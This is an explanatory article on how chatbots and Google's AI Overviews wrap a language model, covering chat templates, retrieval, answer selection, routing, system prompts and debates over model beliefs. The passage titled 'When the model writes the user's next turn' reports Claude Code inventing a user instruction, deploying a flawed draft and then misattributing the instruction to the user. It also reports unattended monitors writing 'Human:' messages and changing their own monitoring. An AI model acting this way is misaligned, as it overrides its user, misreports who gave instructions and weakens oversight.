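# How language models are wrapped to answer questions, and how the wrapping fails

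## What a language model does alone and what is added around it

A large language model is a program that estimates what text is likely to follow a given piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built around such a model, as are AI Overviews, the machine-written answers that Google shows above its search results. On its own, the model cannot take turns in a conversation, search the web or put anything on a screen. Developers add those abilities by surrounding it with standing instructions, a search step, safety checks and a window to type in. The surrounding material goes by several names, including wrapper, scaffolding and harness.

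In everyday speech, people use "language model" for both the bare model and the finished product. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) urged readers to keep the two apart, mainly for philosophical clarity. The distinction also helps in fixing problems. When a product confidently states a falsehood or writes something alarming, the cause may be the model, the wrapper, or a poor fit between them, and fixing the wrong part will not help much.

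### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) defines the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Given the tokens so far, w₁ to wₙ, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a paragraph, separate software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps a few hundred times.

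A setting called the temperature affects how the software draws the next token. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 1, the software draws them in those proportions. At temperature 0, it always takes the most likely one. At 0.5, it squares the three probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which gives roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The same model can therefore give two people different answers to the same question, and how often it does so depends partly on the temperature a developer chose.

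Prediction works slightly differently in training and in generation, as *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) explains. During training, the model always receives real text, and the procedure adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of each token that came next (strictly, the sum of the log probabilities). During generation, the model receives its own earlier output, so a wrong token becomes part of the text on which every later prediction depends.

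A model with only this training is a base model. Base models are very good at predicting the next token. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found that people were consistently worse at it than even fairly small models. Researchers at the time still rated models below people at answering questions, so a model can evidently be better than people at predicting text but worse at answering questions.

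Nor does the training objective mention truth. Shanahan gives three openings for a model to continue: the first person to walk on the Moon was, twinkle twinkle, and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed. The likely continuations are Neil Armstrong, little star and the Shire. A reader sorts these into a fact, a scrap of nursery rhyme and an event in a novel, but the model performs the same operation each time. (Whether a system built on that operation can "know" anything is a matter of dispute.)

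### Why a bare question may go unanswered

On the internet and in books, a question is often followed by something other than its answer, for example when it appears in a list of questions or an exam paper. A language model can therefore make a reasonable prediction of the text without answering, as in two examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports the first from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. If a user types a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might well continue with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, and then the big bang. In the second example, GPT-3 was once given a short program and a question about what one of its lists was for, and it produced four lettered options, as in a multiple-choice test, without picking one.

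Shanahan illustrates the standard remedy with a question about Rwanda. Text that asks which country lies south of Rwanda is not especially likely to continue directly with the statement that Burundi does. But the training data contains many plays and film scripts, in which the speaker's name precedes each line. If one character asks the question and another character's name comes next, an answer becomes a likely continuation.

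The developer writes the opening of a script and hides it from the user. Shanahan's version starts by announcing a conversation between User, who is human, and BOT, "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent". In two sample exchanges, User asks what 2 + 2 is and BOT answers 4, then User asks where Albert Einstein was born and BOT answers Germany. When a person named Alice types her question about Rwanda, the software adds it to the end of the script as User's next line, followed by the label "BOT:". The model receives the whole text and continues it, with luck adding "Burundi is south of Rwanda". The software removes the labels before displaying the text, as Shanahan and colleagues note, so Alice sees only her question and a reply.

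The model and the hidden text made fairly separate contributions to that reply. The association between Burundi and Rwanda's southern border comes from the model's parameters, and a wrong association there would have produced a wrong answer in the same confident form. The hidden text causes the output to take the form of an answer from a speaker whom the script has introduced as knowledgeable.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, describes the machinery around a language model as two loops. Both loops are ordinary software. The model itself, which he calls the bare-bones model, only takes in tokens and returns a probability distribution. The inner loop samples from the distribution repeatedly until it has a complete reply. The outer loop alternates between the user's input and the system's replies, passing the growing transcript to the inner loop each time.

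### Chat templates and stop markers

The inner loop needs a signal that a reply is complete. After BOT's line about Burundi, the most likely next line in the script is one for User, and the model would generate it if the loop kept running. Modern systems deal with this by replacing the script's typed names with reserved tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these as vocabulary entries that carry structure and no linguistic meaning. One marks the start of the user's turn, another the start of the assistant's, and another the end of the text. The fixed pattern in which they appear is called the chat template.

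Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page for widely used model-running software, stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. The developer's program stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant), and a chat template converts the list into one string. The template usually ends the string with the marker that opens an assistant turn, which serves the same purpose as Shanahan's "BOT:". If the developer leaves that marker out, the model may extend the user's message instead of replying to it.

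In OpenAI's format for its gpt-oss models, ending a reply depends on the model generating a stop marker at the right moment and on the surrounding program detecting it. In an example from OpenAI (2025), the user asks for the sum of 2 and 2. The model receives the question between markers that label it as the user's, followed by an opening marker and the word "assistant". It first generates a short working note, on a channel called analysis, saying that this is simple arithmetic. It then opens a second message on a channel called final, gives the sum, and generates the marker that ends the response. That marker is token 200002 in the vocabulary, and the model predicts it just as it predicts words. The program then halts the loop and displays only the final channel. A different stop marker makes the program run a tool, such as a web search, and add the result to the text before the model continues.

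Language models share no standard format for marking roles and turns in a conversation. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that different model families express the same role with entirely different token sequences. Even two models trained further from the same base can use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones drastically reduces performance. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) lists what can go wrong when a developer copies formatted text from one model to another: the boundaries between speakers shift, end markers appear twice, or a reply that the program cut short looks finished. A user would mistake these wrapper faults for stupidity in the model.

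### When the model writes the user's next turn

In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) deliberately provoked the run-on. They had 11 openly available chat models answer questions, then added the marker for a user's turn and had the same model continue. A second language model judged whether the continuation reacted to the answer as a real user might. Its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.726, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). At temperature 0, such reactions were rare. The largest model in the Qwen3.5 family solved 96.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, yet five of the family's eight models never wrote a plausible user's reply on that set. The models mostly repeated the original question or carried on as the assistant.

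Raising the temperature to 1 changed the results for some of the models. One mid-sized Qwen model went from 0% to 22% plausible replies on the mathematics problems, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stayed at 0.1%. So some chat models can still produce the user's side of a conversation, but training has made other continuations more likely. Consistent with this, *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that models built to imitate users performed better overall when they were trained from a base model than from one already tuned to follow instructions.

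In products, the stop marker usually prevents this, but not always. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for the five worst errors in a draft article. It listed five real errors and then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft with the errors still in it, and when Dwyer questioned this, it replied that the instruction had come from him. *Edward James Young's Shortform* describes similar episodes with two Claude models, since superseded, that were monitoring training runs unattended. Between checks, Claude Code wrote messages beginning "Human:". Some of these called for a change in the monitoring, which Claude Code then made.

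It is not settled whether the model or the harness was at fault. In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) blamed the harness for labelling internal messages as the user's. He later added that other people had reported the same problem with other interfaces and models, often in very long conversations, so a fault in one company's harness may not explain every case. Screenshots cannot settle the question because they do not show the markers. A log of the raw tokens would show whether the model generated a user's turn that the program failed to stop, or whether the program mislabelled an ordinary assistant message.

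A similar problem may occur in speech. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports rare cases in testing in which the voice model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. In one, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick*, it shouted "No!" and went on in a voice like the tester's. Besides retraining the model, OpenAI added a separate classifier that compares the outgoing voice with the approved one and ends the conversation if they differ. The model could still imitate users, but the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's internal tests, so this part of the wrapper kept most listeners from hearing the imitations.

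### Training the model to act as an assistant

Shanahan's hidden script makes a base model usable, but developers found they could also change the model itself. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People first wrote good responses to customers' requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on these examples, a step called fine-tuning. People then compared pairs of the model's outputs, and OpenAI used their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

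Human raters preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. They also preferred InstructGPT models when OpenAI gave GPT-3 a prefix meant to put it into an instruction-following mode, which is close to a direct comparison between changing the model and changing the text around it. Still, the extra training used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training, and OpenAI suggests that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

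Shanahan argues that a model trained on raters' preferences is still a model of how text continues, with a somewhat skewed distribution. He imagines a divisive politician called Boris Frump. A base model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment as often as with a crude insult. After training on the preferences of raters who favour neutrality, it might offer "a well-known politician". Training makes the model more likely to produce whatever raters reward, and they can reward a pleasing form more easily than a true statement. In one hand-picked test, a prompt asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 continued with more mock questions and answers, while InstructGPT wrote a measured paragraph about what "some experts believe".

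Traces of the base model survive too. *What Claude Saw Below* describes Claude responding to an open-ended prompt by inventing a user request about a duck, then writing both sides of a dialogue between "Human" and "Assistant". The two kinds of model are also less distinct than the terms suggest, because some developers include question-and-answer material in the first stage of training. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes one such case.

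According to Shanahan, applications rarely used a model without further training even in 2022. Nearly all current products use models trained to act as assistants, so a bare question now usually gets an answer without a script. The wrapper is therefore added to a model whose parameters already reflect a developer's choices about tone, caution and helpfulness, and an overconfident answer may come from those choices as easily as from gaps in the original training data.

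### One question through the layers

Suppose Alice asks a current product her question about Rwanda. Products differ in the order of the steps, and some leave steps out.

The system prompt is the standing instructions that the developer places before Alice's words, such as Hugging Face's example of telling the model to answer everything in the style of a pirate. Retrieval finds documents related to her question, perhaps an encyclopedia entry on Rwanda, and inserts them into the text the model receives. A filter is a separate rule or classifier that blocks, replaces or reroutes a question or an answer, and it would presumably let her question through. Routing is the software's choice of which model or procedure handles the question, for instance a small, cheap model for simple geography. The interface is what Alice types into and reads from, including any labels, links and notices the product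 displays around the answer.

A model may not receive all the text that a user sees in the interface. Language Log's *Conversational common ground* (2026) describes a user who typed a question about Fable directly beneath a notice that Anthropic's Fable 5 model was unavailable. Claude gave priority to a video game of the same name. A reader suggested that this was probably because the notice was only part of the interface and was not in the text Claude received.

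## How developers build the added layers

Developers choose what text reaches a model and what happens to the text it produces. OpenAI, Google and DeepMind described early systems for doing this, including many of the systems' faults, in research papers from 2021 and 2022. Help pages, announcements and copies of system prompts (many of them leaked) describe current products less completely.

### Retrieval step by step

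A model's parameters stop changing when training ends, but many facts keep changing. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), a paper on Google's dialogue model of that name, gives the age of the tennis player Rafael Nadal as an example. A bigger model would not help with this, but retrieval does, because it gives the model a current document when the question arrives.

Before Alice asks which country lies south of Rwanda, software splits a collection of documents into passages, because a whole document may cover many subjects and take up too much of the text the model can read at once. An encyclopedia entry on Rwanda might yield one passage on the country's borders and another on its coffee. A badly placed cut can separate a statement from the sentence that qualifies it.

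An embedding model, separate from the model that writes the answer, then turns each passage into a vector, meaning a list of numbers. It is trained to give similar vectors to texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of retrieval systems, describes questions and documents as sharing one space, so that software can compare them directly. When Alice's question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too.

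Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, give the usual formula for the comparison:

p(passage | query) ∝ exp(embed(passage) · embed(query))

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the scores still have to be divided by their total to become probabilities.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the first measures how much a text concerns Rwanda and the second how much it concerns compass directions (the numbers in real vectors rarely have such clear meanings). Alice's question is (2, 1). The passage on Rwanda's borders is also (2, 1), the passage on Rwandan coffee is (1.5, 0), and a passage on finding south with a compass is (0, 2). The question's inner products with these passages are 5, 3 and 2. Their exponentials are about 148.4,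 20.1 and 7.4, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Software generally takes the few highest-scoring passages, so a system that takes two would give the language model the passages on borders and coffee.

This calculation doesn't check whether a passage is true. A web page that wrongly named Tanzania as Rwanda's southern neighbour would probably have almost the same vector as a correct one, because both pages are about the same things. Any preference for reliable pages has to come from elsewhere, such as the choice of documents or a search engine's ranking.

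Finally, the software inserts the chosen passages into the model's input, typically numbering each one and adding an instruction to answer from them and cite them. The model generates a citation mark the same way it generates any other token, and the interface turns the mark into a link. Alice can follow the link to check the claim, but the passage may not support it.

In its classic form, this pipeline retrieves once and then generates. Mishra and colleagues object that everything then depends on the user's first wording, which may be vague. They also point to questions that need a second search based on the results of the first. A single search will often miss the document that the second search would have found, and the model may fill the gap from what it learned in training.

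### Letting the model run the search

OpenAI built WebGPT to search the web roughly as a person does. It was GPT-3 with further training, connected to Microsoft's Bing through a text-only browser. At each step, a program gave the model a written summary containing the question, the part of the web page in view and a few other details. The model had to respond with a command from a fixed list: search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on the page, quote a passage, or finish. The program then carried out the command and wrote a new summary, which was the model's only memory of earlier steps.

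Whenever the model quoted a passage, the program saved it with the page's title and domain name. Browsing ended when the model gave the finishing command or reached a limit on actions or on the total length of quotations. The program then showed the model the question and the saved quotations, and the model wrote an answer from them.

GPT-3 could not have used this browser without training, because it had never seen the commands. OpenAI collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the browser, and about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose between two of the model's answers. OpenAI had the model quote passages largely so that the people comparing answers could check its claims without researching the subject themselves. Evaluators preferred the best version's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time.

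The design also made the system less likely to decline to answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging careful answers replied "I have no comment" 49% of the time, while WebGPT nearly always attempted an answer. WebGPT was more truthful overall, with 75% of its answers true, but it sometimes relied on very poor sources. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues warned that citations made such answers look more authoritative. They also noted that their training rewarded the model for picking references that raters would find convincing, whether or not they represented the evidence fairly.

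LaMDA's designers had the model draft a reply before searching. In one conversation, a user asked about the sculptures of Rosalie Gascoigne, and the model drafted a reply saying that she had inspired the painter Miró. This was very unlikely, because Gascoigne had her first solo exhibition in the early 1970s, after Miró's active career had ended. The program gave the draft back to the model without showing it to the user. The model then generated a search query, "Miró and Gascoigne", preceded by the letters TS. Because of those letters, the program sent the query to a set of tools (a search system, a calculator and a translator) instead of to the user.

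The first result described Gascoigne's late start as an artist. The model repeated the query and received the next result, which mentioned that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture. The model then wrote a reply to the user that replaced Miró with flower arrangement and linked to the source. The program allowed at most four queries, to prevent an endless loop.

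The model made the false claim about Miró and could revise it after the search. The search results omitted the claim rather than contradicting it, but the model had learned from people's corrections, in about 40,000 annotated turns of dialogue, to replace unsupported claims. In tests, known sources supported 73.2% of LaMDA's responses that made claims about the world. Thoppilan and colleagues point out that an answer supported by a source can still be false if the source is wrong.

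DeepMind's Sparrow searched Google within the dialogue. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes a hidden script much like Shanahan's, with lines for a User and an Agent, to which the team added two more speakers, Search Query and Search Result. The model wrote Search Query's line, and the program sent it to Google. The program then inserted up to 500 characters from a result into the transcript as Search Result's line, and the model continued as Agent.

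This arrangement let DeepMind's program decide whether to search by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to "Search Query" and "Agent" as the next speaker, then continuing with the more likely one. When the program searched every time, raters judged 61% of the answers from the underlying model, Chinchilla, to be plausible and supported by the fragment. When it compared the probabilities first, 70% of the answers given with evidence met that standard. The model was the same in both cases, so the gain came from the rule for when to search, though part of it may reflect easier questions among those the program chose to search for. The finished Sparrow, with further training and a selection step, reached 78%.

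Mishra and colleagues call today's more elaborate versions agentic retrieval and describe them as a loop. The system keeps a working memory that starts with only the user's question. At each step, the model's output selects an action: search, reason, use another tool or stop. The program adds the result to the memory, and the next choice depends on everything in the memory. This lets the system answer questions that take two steps, but a misreading at the second step also becomes part of the evidence at the fifth, much as a wrong token becomes part of the text that a model continues.

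### Choosing among several replies

A developer can also have the model write several replies and show the user only one. WebGPT's best version wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model trained on the human comparisons picked one. People preferred the selected answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, so selection improved the answers without any change to the language model.

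LaMDA first removed every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It then ranked the rest by this score:

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

The same model supplied the probabilities, having learned to predict how crowdworkers would rate a reply. Suppose an honest "I'm not sure" has probabilities of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.1, and the confident story about Miró has 0.85, 0.9 and 0.7. The first scores 3.15 and the second 4.15. None of the three terms measures truth, so the ranking favours the story, and only the later search can stop it from reaching the user. Google added the last two terms to penalise dull replies, because a simple program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% on sensibleness alone. However, these terms can also penalise a reply that honestly admits uncertainty.

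Sparrow's selection step used 23 rules written by DeepMind's researchers, including bans on offering financial advice and claiming to have feelings. The researchers gave human raters one rule at a time and asked them to try to get Sparrow to break it, then judge whether it had. They used these judgments to train a rule model, which estimates the probability that a dialogue breaks a given rule. A separate preference model predicted which replies people would like.

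For each turn, Sparrow produced four replies without searching and four based on search results. The program scored all eight with this formula and showed the best:

score = e^P / (e^P + e^A) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

P is the preference model's score for the reply and A is the average such score, so the first part approaches 1 when a reply scores far above average. Each r is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of the n rules. The second part is the geometric mean of these probabilities, which lowers the score surprisingly little when a reply breaks only one rule. With 23 rules, a reply that certainly follows 22 of them and has only a 1% chance of following the last keeps about 82% of its score. A reply with a high enough preference score could therefore win despite an obvious violation, whereas a strict threshold for each rule would remove it.

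DeepMind also used both models' scores as rewards in training, so the rules shaped the model as well as the choice of reply. When raters tried to make the finished system break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. It did not improve on several rules, including those against medical advice, legal advice, stereotypes and insults. Glaese and colleagues suspected several causes, including a shortage of training data for some rules. They also blamed the search step, which often found convincing pages to support medical or financial replies that the rules were meant to prevent. The developers had not blocked forums from the search.

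### Google's AI Overviews

By May 2026, Google's AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to the company's *I/O 2026* (2026). Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) outlines how the feature combines a customised version of Gemini, Google's family of models, with the company's existing search ranking and its database of facts, the Knowledge Graph. The ranking systems find pages, the model writes a summary from them, and the interface shows links beside it.

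In May 2026 Google (2026) announced a guide for website owners. The guide describes query fan-out, a technique in which the model writes several related searches and the system runs them at the same time. If a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the additional searches might cover the best herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention. To be eligible as a source, a page must be in Google's index and allowed to appear in ordinary results with a snippet. Google says owners do not need to divide their pages into small pieces, because its systems can find the relevant part of a longer page.

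The model's choice of searches therefore helps determine what evidence it receives. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches from a US location in March and April 2026. Of the web domains cited in the Overviews, 29.8% did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. They infer that Google selects these sources by a different mechanism from its normal ranking. Fan-out is one possible explanation, since a good page about herbicides need not rank highly for the user's original question about lawns.

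Many searches produce no Overview. Google's systems are meant to show one only when it adds something to the ordinary results and they have high confidence in its quality. Google tries to suppress Overviews on highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and may leave them out for breaking news. It also tries to withhold them when the web offers little reliable material, as with nonsensical searches, and to keep satire out of them. When the wrapper withholds an Overview, the user sees ordinary links, with no indication of whether the reason was the topic, the evidence or redundancy.

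Google does not publish the thresholds or the list of topics, so Xu and colleagues could only observe the results. An Overview, which is a machine-written answer, appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of other searches. The rates were markedly lower on politically sensitive subjects.

Google has long maintained that this design makes Overviews different from chatbots. In *AI Overviews*, a blog post of May 2024, it said that Overviews generally do not "hallucinate" as other products might, because they show only information backed up by top web results, and that errors usually had other causes, such as misinterpreting the user's query. Much the same claim appears in the 2025 document. An earlier draft, *How AI Overviews in Search Work*, became an exhibit in the US antitrust litigation against Google. It carries approvals from product, communications and legal staff,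 and a note that most of the text came from an earlier explainer and from statements already given to the press. The account was therefore public relations material as well as technical description, though that does not make it false.

Retrieval should make hallucination rarer if the word means inventing facts with no source. But a model can also misread a good page, or combine two pages into a statement that neither supports, and present the error just as confidently. Nakano and colleagues had found such errors in WebGPT, mostly from paraphrasing or combining sources. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that responses may include mistakes, and Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims they checked. The 2024 claim is therefore best read as a description of what the design is meant to do.

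AI Mode, a related Google product, answers in a conversation and appears for far more searches. Google was more direct about its errors in 2025, acknowledging that AI Mode may in rare cases confidently present inaccurate information. Google trained the model further by rewarding statements likely to be accurate and supported by the retrieved material. It also warned that the wording of a question can change the answer. A user who asks why an iguana is a good pet may get a different answer from one who asks why it isn't, partly because the system retrieves different pages for each question.

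### Routing and memory

The model behind a product can change while its name and appearance stay the same. When Google introduced Gemini 3 in November 2025, a router sent it only the hardest AI Overview questions (Engadget, *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*). In January 2026, Gemini 3 became the default for all AI Overview questions (Google, *The latest AI news we announced in January*). In November 2026, Google announced another model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for Search worldwide (Stein, 2026, *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*). It became the default in AI Mode, while AI Overviews used it only for the hardest questions (Southern, 2026, *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*).

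Four days later, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* that AI Mode's heading no longer showed which Gemini model was in use. Paying subscribers could also get a different model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Someone who receives a bad answer therefore cannot easily tell which model wrote it, and a second attempt may go to a different model. Routing also complicates research. Xu and colleagues collected their data while Gemini 3 was the default for Overviews, so their figures may not hold for questions that Google now sends to Hydrogen.

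Memory changes the text that the model receives. Google's *A new era for AI Search*, from May 2026, describes how a user can ask a follow-up question beneath an AI Overview and move into AI Mode with the context preserved. A user who has just compared cats and dogs can then ask "which one lives longer?" without naming them again. Google warned in 2025 that context can get lost or carry over into a question that the user meant to be separate. AI Mode users can also connect their Gmail and Google Photos, so two people who type identical words may give the model quite different text, and neither sees all of it.

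ChatGPT and Claude also have search and memory features, and their system prompts give some idea of how these work. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) checked a sample of prompts for 13 kinds of ability, including web search, memory of past chats, running code and creating images. The prompts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each described all of them except searching social media. A description in a prompt shows what the developer told the model it could do, but not whether the feature was switched on for a particular user.

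### What system prompts contain

Patsakis and colleagues gathered 407 system prompts from 62 companies, using four online collections maintained by volunteers. Removing near-duplicates left 370. They split each prompt into paragraph-sized blocks and used a simple program to sort the blocks into categories by the words in them. About 58% of the words fell under tools and protocol, which covers what each tool does, when to call it and how to format the request. Formatting and style took 12.4%, memory and context 7.4%, and safety policy 5.4%.

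The most forceful instructions show a similar pattern. Of 4,725 lines with words such as "CRITICAL" or "NEVER", 639 concerned the use of tools, 229 concerned accuracy or hallucination, and only 56 concerned harmful content. Patsakis and colleagues argue that leaked prompts are more like configuration files than confessions about a company's values, which is how people often read them. The routine parts of a prompt may be the most useful for explaining a wrong answer, since they can include the instructions on when to search and how to cite.

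Anthropic publishes system prompts for Claude. For five Claude models, the collections contained both the published prompt and a leaked one, so the two could be compared directly.

| Average for five Claude models | Published prompt | Leaked prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 3,080 | 20,215 |
| Share on tools and protocol | 17.1% | 57.2% |
| Share on safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |

The leaked prompts apparently contain more safety text than the published ones, even though it makes up a smaller share of the total. It accounts for 8.9% of 20,215 words in the leaked versions, or roughly 1,800, compared with 34.5% of 3,080 in the published ones, or roughly 1,100. The leaked prompts also contain a great deal about tools. In four of the five pairs, between 76% and 94% of the published prompt's five-word sequences recur in the leaked one, which is some evidence that those leaks are genuine.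 In the fifth pair, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 38% do. On this evidence, the published prompts are accurate but leave out most of the wrapper.

These percentages are imprecise. Apart from 31 prompts that Anthropic published, the documents are leaks or reconstructions that nobody has verified, and some may be incomplete or altered. The sorting program correctly classified 35 of 48 test blocks, or 73%, but only four of six in each of the two categories that matter most here, tools and safety. That check was itself scored automatically instead of by independent human judges. Errors at this rate could change the 58% considerably, though they would have to run overwhelmingly in one direction to close the gap with safety. Length is also a poor measure of influence, because one sentence about safety can matter more than pages on how to format a table.

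Long prompts are hard to keep up to date. Patsakis and colleagues counted details that could expire, such as dates, web addresses, version numbers and model names. They found 922 in the 34,900-word prompt for Cowork, an Anthropic product that carries out tasks for the user. Many were repeats, with only 15 different names among the 753 mentions of models. The count does not establish that any of these details were out of date. If one were, the model might confidently repeat it, and developers would need to correct the prompt rather than retrain the model.

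Prompts can also contain instructions that seem to conflict. Of the 407 files, 286 included requests for both brevity and thoroughness, and 85 included instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. Some of these pairs are probably harmless, since a prompt may sensibly ask for short answers to simple questions and long ones to hard questions. When two instructions do conflict, which one prevails depends on the model, and the developer may not learn which until a user encounters the result.

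## Theories of what the system is doing when it answers

Some researchers describe a system answering a question as predicting text, others as playing a character or guessing like a student in an exam. Knowing how the product is assembled does not settle which description to use, and they can all be true at once. But they lead to different expectations about when an answer will be false, and about whether to fix the model or the wrapper.

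### Whether a language model can have beliefs

Shanahan made the sceptical case in 2022 by comparing two answers to Alice's question about which country is south of Rwanda. Her friend Bob says he thinks it is Burundi, and BOT, the system with the hidden script, gives the same answer. Unlike BOT, Bob knows that Alice asked, wants to tell her something and expects his words to affect what she believes. If she doubts him, he can also look it up or ask someone who knows, which BOT cannot do.

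Shanahan grants that the model inside BOT knows which words tend to follow which, but he denies that this amounts to knowing where Burundi is. In his nursery-rhyme example, a model may "know" that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but nobody can know *that twinkle twinkle little*, because those words don't state anything. The sentences about Neil Armstrong and Frodo do state something, but only people connect the first to the Moon and the second to a novel. Shanahan accepts that a model stores knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does. If Alice said that Wikipedia knew about Burundi, though, she would be using a figure of speech.

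Shanahan argues that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can revise them when evidence from the world contradicts them. A bare model has no access to such evidence, but a whole product might. He therefore thinks it makes sense to ask whether a product has beliefs, although he thinks BOT has none.

Shanahan finds it more tempting to speak of belief when a system uses retrieval. He imagines one that regularly consults Wikipedia and edits the model's parameters to keep its predictions accurate. He still declines to say it has beliefs, because a text predictor that consults Wikipedia does not share a world with other speakers, as Alice does. This is the hardest part of his argument to test, since it is unclear what a machine would have to do to count as sharing that world.

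He gives the example of a system that describes photographs, which may output "dog" because the picture contains a kennel, and kennels often appear near dogs in its training data. Retrieval carries a similar risk because it matches passages by subject, whether or not they are true.

Further training on human preferences does not change Shanahan's answer, because in his view it only skews the model's distribution. He imagines building a model entirely from ratings, starting with random tokens and rewarding any meaningful fragment. With enough raters and an extremely long time, the result would have abilities comparable to a model trained on text. His point is about what kind of thing the model is, and he agrees that preference training can improve factual accuracy and reduce fabrication.

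Some readers took this to mean that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. In his 2024 reply, Shanahan rejected that reading and regretted some of his wording, including his claim that a bare model does not "really know anything". He said he was making a point about how to use words. People can say loosely that ChatGPT "thinks" someone wrote a certain paper, but the word "belief" does not always fit a chatbot's statement, even when it would fit the same statement from a person.

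He also proposed a scale on which the word "belief" needs fewer caveats at each step up. The bare model is at the bottom, followed by the simple chatbot, systems that take in images, systems that fetch web pages or run code, and finally systems with a body, real or simulated. His test case is whether a pot contains water. A person can go and look, but a simple chatbot cannot. Many current products search the web and run code, so what he wrote about BOT in 2022 does not apply directly to them. A system's place on the scale also does not indicate its accuracy, since a robot that can inspect the pot might still be worse at geography than a simple chatbot.

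### The assistant as a character

Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that words such as "believes" could apply to a character that the model plays, rather than to the model. In BOT's case, the character is the knowledgeable assistant in the hidden script. They credit a refinement of this idea to a 2022 forum post by the pseudonymous writer Janus. In the refined version, the model is a simulator that can produce many characters and is never fixed to one, and each new line of dialogue makes some characters more likely and others less likely.

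They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, puts a series of yes-or-no questions to it, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something consistent with all its answers. If the user has the software regenerate that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. It had never chosen one. (A developer could change this by having the model write its choice in a hidden note, which is a repair to the wrapper.)

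The same trick helps to distinguish between kinds of false answer. Suppose a model with no search tool finished training before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. It will say nearly every time that France are the champions, as a well-informed person in 2018 would have done. If a model is making something up, repeated attempts should produce answers that differ widely in meaning. A model playing a dishonest character may also be consistent within one conversation, but comparing several conversations can reveal the dishonesty. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a crooked car dealer who misleads one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knows.

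A developer can use this to diagnose a bad answer by asking the same question several times. A stable but outdated answer means the system needs a newer document, while widely varying answers suggest that it should have declined to answer. The test needs some randomness, because at temperature 0 even an invented answer will usually be the same each time. Shanahan and colleagues also had base models in mind, and said it was unclear how well their account would apply after further training.

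Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, extend the account to trained assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during its first stage of training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this account, a training example teaches the model what sort of character would give the response, as well as the response itself.

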